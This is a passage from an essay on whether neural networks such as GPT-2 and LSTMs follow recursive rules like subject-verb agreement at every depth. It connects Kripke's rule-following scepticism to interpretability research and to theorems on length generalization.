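This reply is correct but incomplete. The argument shows that test results are not enough without further assumptions, and physicists have good ones for copper. All pieces of copper have the same structure, and this structure explains why they conduct. A network has the same weights at every depth, but its activations differ, so an experimenter needs some reason to think that those differences don't matter.

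There is also a fact about the untested pieces of copper, but Saul Kripke's book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises the worry that there may be no such fact about the untested cases of a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of a speaker who has never added numbers as large as 57 and now answers "125" to "68 + 57". A sceptic suggests that by "plus" the speaker always meant quaddition, which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Everything the speaker has said in the past fits this hypothesis, which makes 5 the right answer.

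In the original example, the speaker's disposition to say "125", even if nobody had asked, seems to separate addition from quaddition. Kripke therefore changes the example so that quaddition agrees with addition for all numbers small enough for the speaker to have any disposition to add them, and differs for larger ones. The speaker's dispositions have a limit because people die and some numbers are too long to read in a lifetime. No disposition separates the two functions in this version, and Kripke's sceptic concludes that nothing else about the speaker does either.

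This version of the problem doesn't arise for a network on inputs that fit in its context window. GPT-2's weights determine which verb it gives for each of the 10³⁴¹ subjects at depth 340, including those nobody will ever enter, so there is a fact about each verb even if we don't know it. For inputs longer than the window, the network's situation closely resembles that of Kripke's speaker.

Only part of Kripke's challenge applies to tacit knowledge. The sceptic asks what makes "125" the correct answer, given what the speaker means. In subject-verb agreement, English grammar already makes "are" correct after "the keys", so the question is whether one of the network's states produces that verb in every case.

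### What the replies to Kripke would require of a network

Simon Blackburn answered Kripke by comparing the speaker to a fragile glass. The glass would break if struck on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before anyone got it there. Similarly, the speaker might be said to have dispositions for numbers too large for them to add in practice. Paul Boghossian argued that the cases differ because we can imagine the glass unchanged on Alpha Centauri, but a person would need something like a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. With such a brain, the person would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody takes that as a sign that they have a talent for chess now.

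Each description fits some networks. GPT-2 learnt a separate vector for each of its 1,024 positions. It has no vector for position 1,025, so anyone extending the window has to supply new numbers, and the verb the network produces at depth 341 may depend on which numbers they choose. This is like the case of the larger brain. Other transformers use a fixed formula to calculate positional information from the distance between tokens. The same weights then apply to a text of any length, and a longer text requires only more memory and time. Such a network is more like the glass, because there is a definite answer to what it would do at depth 10,000, though it may not produce the right verb.

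Jared Warren proposed a more detailed reply in 2020. According to Guardo's *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster* (2021), Warren distinguishes three kinds of disposition. A person may have a simple disposition to give the sum of two small numbers directly. The same person has a complex disposition to answer 3,997 when asked for 1,091 + 2,906, because they would reach it by adding digit after digit. They would die before they finished adding numbers with a billion digits, but they are still disposed to carry out each single step. For example, a very slow adder who would die before reaching the fourteenth column is still disposed to add 1 and 3 when they occur in that column. Warren calls a set of such linked dispositions a composite disposition to give the sum.

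A network that reads one word at a time, such as an LSTM, could have composite dispositions. In the relevant step, the network would start in a state that holds "plural", read "near the door", and end in a state that still holds "plural". If this happens in every state that ever longer subjects would produce, the steps together preserve "plural" across subjects of any length. An experimenter can test a single step far into a sentence by starting the network from a state recorded there.

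But for Warren, adding 1 and 3 is the same task in the fourteenth column as in the first, apart from the carried digit. A network's state after the fourteenth phrase may differ from any earlier state, and that may make the next step fail. For example, the bracket machine with limited room performs every step correctly until its stack is full.

The reply is harder to apply to transformers. A transformer passes all tokens through a fixed number of layers, so a longer subject gives it more tokens to process in the same number of steps, as in the calculation where the 21st attractor outweighed the head noun. A model that wrote down the head noun and repeated it after each phrase would be more like a person with pencil and paper.

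Guardo thinks that Warren's answer to the problem of huge numbers looks promising and objects to the theory on a different ground. People are also disposed to make mistakes, for instance when drunk or tired, and Warren counts only the dispositions they have in normal conditions. Guardo asks why those dispositions, and not the others, should determine meaning. Anyone who credits a network with an unlimited rule because its single steps look right, even though whole sentences go wrong from depth 21, owes an answer to the same question. (This is the defence by competence and performance again, with "steps" in the place of "competence".)

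Båve (2020), in *Semantic Dispositionalism Without Exceptions*, denies that someone who means addition must be disposed to give every sum. People can know what "prime" means without being able to tell, for every number, whether it is prime. Båve instead ties having a concept to some very easy task, and works this out for the concept "and". Slightly simplified, half of the condition is that, for any propositions p and q, a thinker who considered inferring p from "p and q" and had no motivating reason against it would infer p at once. The other half concerns the inference from p and q to "p and q".

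Propositions too complex for anyone to entertain are not counterexamples to the condition, because nobody considers inferences from them. The condition still covers them, since it requires that the thinker would make the inference if they considered it. Båve also allows for brain failures, such as a neuron that doesn't fire, by requiring only that the condition hold sufficiently often.

A comparable condition for agreement could be that, for any subject, if the site held the head noun's number, the network would choose the matching verb. Of the two networks described earlier, one fills its site at every depth but ignores it in long sentences, so it fails this condition. The other leaves its site empty in long sentences but would use the number if it were there, so it passes. By Evans's criterion, neither network knows the full rule, because an empty site explains no responses. Båve's condition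 is more lenient here, and a defender would have to argue that finding the head noun is a separate ability from knowing the agreement rule, which is hard to accept when the rule specifies which noun the verb agrees with.

The condition also begins with "for any subject". It changes what must be true of deep sentences, but the experimenter still has the same finite evidence about them.

David Lewis suggested another way to exclude quaddition. Adding goes on in the same way with larger numbers, while quadding does something different, which in Lewis's words makes it "worse by a disjunction". Boghossian doubts that the notion of naturalness behind this remark extends to mathematical functions. A simpler worry about networks is that a preference for uniform rules would give the wrong answer when a finite memory runs out of room or an attention weight becomes too small. Both are natural things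 to happen in a network, even though the rival rule that switches to "is" at depth 41 looks unnatural.

### Simplified models that failed on deeper brackets

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) showed that explanations can match a network on familiar inputs but not on more deeply nested ones. The experiment used small two-layer transformers trained on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested at most 10 deep. Even this bounded language is too large to list, since a stack that holds up to 10 brackets of 20 types can have about 11 trillion different contents.

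They scored the networks on closing brackets at least ten positions away from their opening brackets. Accuracy was perfect on new strings with familiar arrangements of opening and closing brackets, and nearly perfect on new arrangements. On strings with deeper nesting than in training, it was about 75 per cent. The networks seemed to compute the depth at each position in the first layer, then use this depth in the second layer to attend to the most recent unmatched bracket.

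Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second layer with methods researchers often use to understand networks, and ran the simplified versions in place of the original. One method kept only the few directions along which the activations that control attention varied most. With four directions, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, its predictions differed considerably from those of the original, which were almost perfect. Even with eight directions, it did poorly at depths 11 and 12 in cases where the original succeeded. The simplified activations mainly preserved coarse features, such as whether a depth was odd or even, which were usually enough for the familiar strings.

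Another method made the second layer attend only to the token with the highest score. This model matched the original on new arrangements, including those longer than 32 brackets, and differed from it only at greater depths, where it did slightly better. In some of these cases, the original gave most of its attention to the correct bracket but some to others, and the simplified version removed this interference.

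A researcher who trusted the reduced set of directions would have underestimated how far the network generalizes, and one who trusted the single-token version would have overestimated it. The second case comes close to mistaking a bounded rival rule for the recursive one. It also shows that passing a test of length does not guarantee passing a test of depth, even on the same task.

The experiments used tiny networks and did not involve swaps. Friedman and colleagues simplified one component at a time, and they mention that including deeper strings in the data used for the simplification might reduce the gap. Somewhat larger networks trained on Java functions with at most three levels of brackets showed no noticeable gap on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because the surrounding code helps predict the next bracket. They did show a gap on programs in other languages. An explanation can therefore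 fail on inputs that differ in something other than depth, and an experimenter who tested only deeper Java functions would have missed the problem.

### Later results

Newer studies have found similar gaps. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained many transformers to classify strings of parentheses, using data that fitted two rules. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires each closing parenthesis to match an earlier opening one. The string ")(" satisfies only the counting rule, but the training data contained no strings on which the two rules disagree, so a network could reach perfect accuracy with either.

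Independently trained networks clustered around systematic rules when the researchers tested them on strings for which the competing rules give different answers. This is encouraging, because it suggests that networks don't adopt just any of the endless rules that fit their data. The intervention results were less encouraging. When the researchers disabled parts of the networks, the effects on familiar strings correlated only weakly with the effects on unfamiliar ones. A component that matters on the tested inputs may therefore matter much less, or much more, on others.

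Several studies of this kind look for a circuit, a small part of a network that is supposed to carry out a task by itself. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a circuit identified on one variant of a task can fail on another, and that the circuits found on the two variants may share few connections. When the researchers mixed two tasks that a model handles by different mechanisms, the usual methods returned one circuit that contained both mechanisms and scored about as well as the separate circuits. An average IIA can hide two sites in the same way. The researchers propose grouping the examples first, then looking for a circuit for each group, and they treat the groups as hypotheses that need further tests.

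Circuits can also be checked on inputs that the model gets wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, 2026) examined circuits in GPT-2 for a task in which the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Zhang replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with average values and compared the circuit's answer with the full model's. The circuits agreed with the model on 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of the prompts it answered correctly, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of those it got wrong, so they matched the correct answers more closely than they matched the model's.

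Zhang concludes that a circuit should also reproduce the model's errors, and that even this would not be enough. This requirement is useful for testing recursive rules, because a bounded rival differs from the rule in the errors it predicts. The plain head-noun rule predicts no errors at any depth, while the calculation with attention weights predicts a wrong verb from the 21st attractor on. An experimenter can check that prediction with a few long sentences.

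## Assumptions that extend a finite test to every length

The argument against finite tests assumes that a bounded rival exists for every length. That is true if the rival can be any network, but an experimenter studies one network with a known size and design. An assumption about that network can rule out every rival whose limit lies beyond the tested depths. The assumption may be that the network has a limited number of internal states, that every step works like the one before, that networks of its type can compute or learn only certain things, or that simple mechanisms should be preferred.

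### A limited number of states

A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string one letter at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Its current state and the next letter determine its next state. Some states are accepting, and the machine accepts a string if it finishes in one of them.

If two such machines with m and n states ever give different answers, they do so on some string of length at most m + n − 2. *Remarks on Separating Words* (Demaine, Eisenstat and colleagues, 2011) states that this follows from the usual procedure for removing superfluous states from an automaton, and that no smaller bound holds in general. *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2025) gives a proof, roughly as follows.

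1. Treat the two machines as one collection of m + n states. Put the accepting states in one group and the rest in another. (If either group is empty, the machines agree on every string.)
2. Split a group whenever some letter takes two of its members into different groups. After i rounds, two states share a group exactly when no string of length i or less takes one of them to acceptance and the other to rejection.
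3. Each round depends only on the groups that the previous round left. Once a round splits nothing, no later round will.
4. Every round that splits something adds at least one group. The process starts with two groups and can't produce more than m + n, so at most m + n − 2 rounds split anything.
5. If the starting states of the two machines still share a group after those rounds, no string of any length separates the machines.

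For two machines with four states each, the bound is 6. An alphabet of two letters has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 127 strings of length 6 or less, and two such machines that agree on all 127 agree on every string.

Testing up to the full length can be necessary. For example, one machine rejects a string if its length leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, and another rejects a string if its length leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4. The first has three states and the second has four. Both accept strings of length 0 and 1, reject those of length 2, and accept those of length 3 and 4. They first differ at length 5, which is 3 + 4 − 2.

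We can also use the bound to work out how many states a bounded rival needs. If the machines read sentences with a plural head noun one phrase at a time, the recursive rule needs a single state, "plural". A rival that switches to "is" at the 41st phrase needs 42 states, one for each depth from 0 to 40 and one for everything deeper. The bound is then 1 + 42 − 2 = 41, the depth at which the two machines first give different outputs. An experimenter who knew that the network had at most ten states could stop testing at depth 9.

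The argument so far covers only outputs, whereas Evans's criterion concerns causes. We can include swaps by treating each one as an extra letter. Setting the site to plural takes each state of the machine to another state, just as reading a letter does, so the same proof covers strings that mix ordinary letters and swaps. With two ordinary letters and two swaps, testing the two four-state machines would take 5,461 tests instead of 127.

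All this depends on knowing the number of states, which behaviour alone can't reveal, because the 42-state rival behaves like a one-state machine down to depth 40. Counting the states a network could have in principle doesn't help much either. If the English LSTM with 1,300 units stored one 16-bit number per unit, it would have 2^20,800 possible states, or about 10^6,261, which is a finite bound but far too large to be useful.

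### Rules that need a stack

A machine choosing the verb after "The key on the table near the door" has to remember only whether "key" is singular or plural, however many phrases follow it. With centre-embedded clauses, it must remember this for the subject of every unfinished clause, and in the right order. No finite automaton can do this at every depth. Linguists and computer scientists describe such patterns with context-free grammars, whose rules can put a phrase inside another phrase of the same kind, with material on both sides.

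Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, proved that no computable bound on length exists for these grammars. They first suppose that a program could take the sizes of two grammars and return a length N such that, if the grammars describe different languages, they differ on some string no longer than N. We could then find out whether any two grammars describe the same language by comparing them on all strings up to length N. But computer scientists proved decades ago that no program can decide this for every pair of grammars, so the program can't exist.

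For each grammar size, some string length is enough to tell apart every pair of grammars that differ, because there are only finitely many such pairs and each differs on some finite string. But no program can calculate that length from the size. However fast a formula grows, some pair of grammars will agree up to the length it gives and differ later.

The result is about context-free grammars in general and need not hold for particular families. In the 1990s, Géraud Sénizergues proved that a program can decide equivalence for deterministic stack machines, which include the machine that matches brackets. Chen and colleagues show that a computable bound exists exactly when equivalence is decidable, so those machines have one, though it may be enormous.

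### One step that holds everywhere

A network with an astronomical number of states may behave the same way in nearly all of them. An experimenter can therefore group the states by the value they give to a variable such as NUMBER, and then check how single steps move the network between groups.

Let h be the network's state, x the next phrase, and f the network's update, so that f(h, x) is the state after reading x. The high-level model has a state s and an update F. For agreement, F leaves the number unchanged. A function τ maps network states to high-level states. We choose a set S of network states and assume three things.

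- **Start:** the state h₀ after the head noun is in S, and τ(h₀) = s₀.
- **Step:** τ(f(h, x)) = F(τ(h), x) for every h in S and every phrase x.
- **Closure:** f(h, x) is in S for every h in S and every phrase x.

Suppose that after n phrases the network's state hₙ is in S and τ(hₙ) = sₙ. The step condition gives

τ(hₙ₊₁) = τ(f(hₙ, x)) = F(τ(hₙ), x) = F(sₙ, x) = sₙ₊₁

and closure keeps hₙ₊₁ in S, so we can repeat the argument for the next phrase. The start condition covers n = 0, so the network and the model agree at every depth. If the network also picks the right verb from every state in S, it is never wrong. The argument extends to swaps too. If copying a value from a source leaves the network in a state in S with the source's number, the two will go on agreeing through any number of further phrases.

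Experimenters can test the start directly and the step on as many states as they like, but a finite test leaves closure open. For example, two networks could both store a plural as the number 1 and read any positive number as plural. With each phrase, the first network replaces the stored number h with 0.5h + 0.4, and the second replaces it with h − 0.02.

| Phrases read | First network | Second network |
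|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.8002 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 0.8000 | 0.20 |
| 51 | 0.8000 | −0.02 |

In a test down to depth 40, every step in both networks preserves the plural. For the first network, we can take S to be all numbers from 0.8 to 1. The update sends 0.8 to 0.8, 1 to 0.9, and every number in between to a number between 0.8 and 0.9, so S is closed and the plural is preserved at every depth. The second network has no such set. The set of states from 0.2 to 1 isn't closed, because 0.2 leads to 0.18, and if we enlarge S to all positive numbers, the step condition fails at 0.01.

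Warren's composite dispositions, which rely on single steps working alike at every point, need the same premise.

The proof took only two lines of arithmetic for a network whose state is a single number. A real network's state has thousands, and the experimenter would have to bound the update over a region of states for every word in the vocabulary. The region must be large enough to be closed under the update and small enough for the step condition to hold throughout. Without a proof, the experimenter can still check whether deeper sentences keep producing new states. In the first network, the states soon settle near 0.8. In the second, each new depth produces a lower value than any before, which is a reason to test further.

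This approach suits recurrent networks such as LSTMs, which overwrite a fixed-size state at each word. A transformer keeps a store of records, one for each token it has read, and uses all of them to process later tokens. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, point out that activations are never removed from this store. We can still treat the whole store as the network's state, but that state grows with the text. S would then have to include stores of every size, and checking the step condition would require a proof covering every length, which the inductive step was meant to avoid.

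### A model with infinitely many variables

A high-level model can itself cover inputs of every length. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues give the example of bubble sort, a simple way to sort a list. The algorithm compares the first two items and swaps them if the left one is larger, then does the same with the second and third, and so on to the end of the list. It repeats this pass until nothing changes. For example, the first pass turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, and the second makes no swaps, so the algorithm stops.

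Their causal model has an infinite grid of variables. Each row contains the list as it stands before a pass. Further variables hold the result of each comparison and the item that the algorithm is carrying to the right. A blank value marks the places that a short list doesn't use. Except at the edges, the same few functions determine the variables at every position in every row, so a finite description covers infinitely many variables.

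Geiger and colleagues then simplify the model in stages. They first leave out the comparisons and the carried items, so that each row follows directly from the one above. Next they merge each column into one variable that holds its entire history. The merged variables depend on one another circularly, because the histories must fit together as one run of the algorithm. Finally, they keep only the value each history settles on, which leaves a model that takes a list and returns it sorted.

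The example shows that causal abstraction can make sense for rules with unbounded domains, not only for finite models. The example works because the functions are the same in every row by definition. In a trained network, we would have to establish that they are the same.

A transformer also has a fixed number of layers. One with 12 layers that carried out one pass per layer would sort any list of 13 items. But each pass moves the smallest item at most one place to the left, so if a list of 14 had its smallest item at the end, that item would reach only the second place. The network would therefore be a bounded rival of sorting, even though it implemented the first 12 passes of the algorithm perfectly.

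### What transformers can learn from short inputs

Length generalization is a model's ability to handle inputs longer than those it trained on. It varies greatly from task to task. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments from 2021 in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters trained on adding 15-digit numbers and couldn't add 20-digit ones. Models trained on 30-digit numbers could add 60-digit ones.

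In 2023, Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers generalize to longer inputs on tasks that a short program in a restricted language can solve. Xinting Huang and colleagues made this precise in 2024 with a language called C-RASP, whose programs count symbols and compare the counts. They proved that, with an idealized learning procedure, transformers generalize on the tasks that C-RASP can express. But the theorem guarantees only that training on long enough inputs will eventually succeed. It doesn't specify how long, so an experimenter who has tested down to depth 40 can't use it to determine whether 40 is enough.

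In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) gave the first estimates of the required training length. They proved that a transformer generalizes once its internal behaviour on long inputs can be "simulated" by its behaviour on the shorter training inputs. This resembles the closure condition, which also requires that long inputs lead to nothing essentially new.

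Chen and colleagues bounded the string length needed to tell simple C-RASP programs apart. One of their one-layer programs might accept a string of 0s and 1s if more than 8/9 of its symbols are 1s. A program with the threshold 9/10 gives the same answers on all strings of up to nine symbols, and the two first differ on strings of ten symbols with nine 1s. Programs with the thresholds 98/99 and 99/100 first differ at length 100. If the whole numbers in a program are at most T, the required length grows no faster than T². For a restricted family of two-layer programs, it may grow like a power of T whose exponent depends on the number of parts in the first layer.

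Yang and colleagues proved that without those restrictions, there is no computable bound for programs with two or more layers. For any equation between polynomials with whole-number coefficients, they build a two-layer C-RASP program that accepts at least one string if the equation has a solution in whole numbers, and no string otherwise. The counts of the different letters in any accepted string form a solution. No program can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution. A computable bound would make that possible, because we could run the C-RASP program on every string up to the bound and compare it with a program that rejects everything. The result also holds for transformers with two or more layers, provided that their attention can use more precise numbers as the text gets longer.

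Real computers store numbers with a fixed precision, and under that assumption the required test length is bounded again. Yang and colleagues show that it is at most exponential in the size of the program or transformer, and that the worst cases need such lengths. Short tests can miss a limit because even a small program can have a large one. A program that follows the agreement rule only up to depth k has to contain the number k, which takes about log₂ k binary digits, so one more digit doubles the depth at which the program can go wrong.

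Henry and colleagues prove that for any two transformers with fixed precision and no information about position, there is a length C, which depends on their sizes, such that if the two agree on all strings up to length C, they agree on all strings. The proof uses an automaton that reads a string and enters an error state when the transformers' outputs differ. Because the automaton's stored record only grows, it can stay in a state but can never return to one it has left. If a string reaches the error state, deleting every symbol that didn't change the automaton's state leaves a string that still reaches the error state and visits no state twice. The remaining string is therefore no longer than the automaton's longest path.

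C is huge. Henry and colleagues give two formulas for it and use whichever is smaller. One contains the number of values an activation can take, raised to the power of an attention head's width plus one. With 16-bit numbers and a width of 64, that factor alone is about 10^313. They acknowledge that their constants are too large for realistic predictions.

The theorem also extends to averages. If two transformers differ on at most a share ε of random strings up to a sufficient length K, they differ on less than 3ε of the random strings up to any greater length. For fixed-precision transformers, this provides the guarantee that no average could give without assumptions. But the strings are random sequences of letters, which would hardly ever form deeply nested sentences, so the transformers could differ on every such sentence and still differ on less than 3ε of the strings.

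Whatever the constants are, someone who can do only a fixed amount of testing should probably devote more of it to long sentences than to additional short ones. Suppose there are two letters and C is 10. If all strings have length 10, the proof guarantees only that at least 1 in 1,024 takes the automaton as far as it can go. With length 20, the guaranteed share is about 59 per cent. In experiments with ordinary training on three families of artificial tasks, Henry and colleagues found that using longer training strings could greatly reduce the number of strings needed for success at five times the length. More complex tasks required longer strings, while the size of the trained network made relatively little difference.

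These theorems compare outputs, and two transformers can produce the same verb for every sentence even though one has a single state for number and the other has two. The theorems also don't automatically cover swaps, because a swap may give a transformer a store that no string produces.

### Proofs from the weights

We can try to prove something about a single transformer from its weights, instead of reasoning about all transformers of a certain size. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues trained small transformers to return the largest of a few numbers, and proved lower bounds on their accuracy with the help of a computer.

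One way to prove such a bound is to run the transformer on every input, which gives an exact result. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million. A shorter proof uses an account of how the network works, for instance that it attends more to larger numbers and then copies the one it attends to most. The proof has to show that attention to the largest number is strong enough and that everything else in the network is too weak to change the answer. One calculation can then cover many inputs, but each estimate has to allow for the worst case, so the bound on accuracy is usually lower than the real accuracy.

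Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing proofs on 151 trained transformers. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts of the mechanism gave better bounds. Constructing a proof is therefore an independent check on a hypothesis that has passed interchange interventions, because a hypothesis that is right and reasonably complete should help to prove something about inputs that nobody has run.

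The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent pattern. Each may be harmless, but a proof that assumes the worst case for all of them soon gives a weak bound, and larger networks have many more of these errors. The inputs also had a fixed length, so these proofs extend a sample only to a large finite domain. To cover every length, a proof would need an inductive step or a formula with length as a variable, like the one for attention weights.

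### Simple mechanisms native to the system

Most people who believe a network follows a recursive rule have no bound or proof. They think the rule is the simplest explanation of what they have seen, and that rival explanations that add a depth limit do so arbitrarily.

Chen and colleagues study a learner that always picks the least complex hypothesis that fits the data, and they prove that no other learner can guarantee success with shorter strings. When the truth is a finite automaton with c states, this learner finds it once it has seen the answers for all strings up to length 2c − 2. It can be wrong before then. For example, if the true machine is the rival with 42 states, the learner will pick the recursive rule until the data include a sentence of depth 41. A preference for simplicity therefore helps a learner find the truth early if the truth is simple, but it doesn't replace the assumption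 about the number of states.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, offer a different reason to care about which mechanism we ascribe. They start from Sutter and colleagues' theorem that, if we may translate states in any way we like, every network implements every algorithm that gives the same answers. They accept that this counts as implementation, since the translation allows someone to control the network in the way the algorithm predicts, but they deny that it always provides a good explanation.

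Their reason is that we rarely want to explain one fixed set of responses. We see a small sample of a system's behavior and want to know what it will do in other cases, or after further training. The task usually has no sharp limits either. They find it hard to see what more an explanation could provide when we have a complete list of inputs and consider one system at one moment.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a child who sees two pairs of pictures, one of shapes and one of faces, and has to say whether both pairs match or both differ. A natural hypothesis is that the child judges each pair separately and then compares the two judgements. If so, the child should also succeed when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces. If the child fails, the inner state we took to represent sameness represents at most the sameness of certain things.

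A second system gives the same answers but is arranged differently. One of its variables records whether the shapes match, and another computes the final answer directly from all four pictures. No variable records whether the faces match, although we can work that out from the other two. With a suitable translation, this system also implements the algorithm with two separate judgements. But to intervene on one of those judgements, we would have to replace some of the system's functions rather than just change a value. We have little reason to expect this system to handle arrows correctly.

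Geiger and colleagues conclude that an algorithm is a good guide to new inputs only if its variables correspond to states "native to how the system works". They suggest this may partly justify looking for sites with rotations, though they expect some systems to require more complicated translations. They also note evidence that both people and neural networks tend to learn in ways that favour compact descriptions.

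This preference for native mechanisms is of limited help with recursive rules. It counts against a rival with a built-in depth counter, but not against a mechanism whose signal eventually becomes too weak. The attention average from the earlier example, which goes wrong at the 21st attractor, is such a mechanism, and it is both simple and entirely native to a transformer.

### Predicting the answers to new kinds of input

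Whether mechanisms found on familiar inputs help us predict a model's behavior on unfamiliar ones is partly an empirical question. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta. They tried to predict, without knowing the right answer, whether the model's answer to a new prompt was correct.

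The study used five tasks, including naming the recipient of a gift, judging whether a price lies between two limits, and answering multiple-choice exam questions. For each task, the researchers took a high-level model from earlier research and used distributed alignment search to find sites for its variables on familiar prompts. They then altered the prompts in two ways per task, for example by changing the currency, adding typing errors or translating the text. All ten alterations made the model less accurate.

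Their most successful method is a series of swaps, with the new prompt as the source and familiar prompts that the model answers correctly as the bases. In the simplest case, the experimenter copies the value at the site from the new prompt into each base and counts how often the output matches the model's answer to the new prompt. If they usually match, the method predicts that this answer is correct.

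Huang and colleagues measured success by the probability that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. The swaps did best in eight of the ten altered settings and beat earlier methods by an average of 13.84 per cent. In the price task, a classifier trained on the activations at the last token of the prompt reached 0.955 on familiar prompts, and the swaps reached 0.907. When the currency changed, the classifier fell to 0.627 and the swaps only to 0.856. Many features of the activations correlate with correct answers on familiar prompts, but those that help to cause the answers were much more likely to remain predictive when the setting changed.

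This supports the general idea that a causal mechanism is a better guide to new inputs than a correlation, but it is weaker evidence about length. Only one of the ten alterations made the prompts longer, and the model's accuracy on those prompts fell only from 97 to 96 per cent. The method also requires running the model on each new prompt, so it can examine a sentence of depth 41 but can't use shallower sentences to predict what the model will do at that depth.

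A correct prediction doesn't guarantee that the network used the site, either. The agreement network described earlier keeps the head noun's number at the site at every depth but follows the last noun in deep sentences. Copying the site from a deep sentence into a shallow one produces the verb for the head noun. This matches the network's own answer to the deep sentence exactly when the last noun has the same number as the head noun, which is also when that answer is correct. The method would therefore identify every right and wrong verb in the deep sentences, although the network doesn't use the site to choose any of them.
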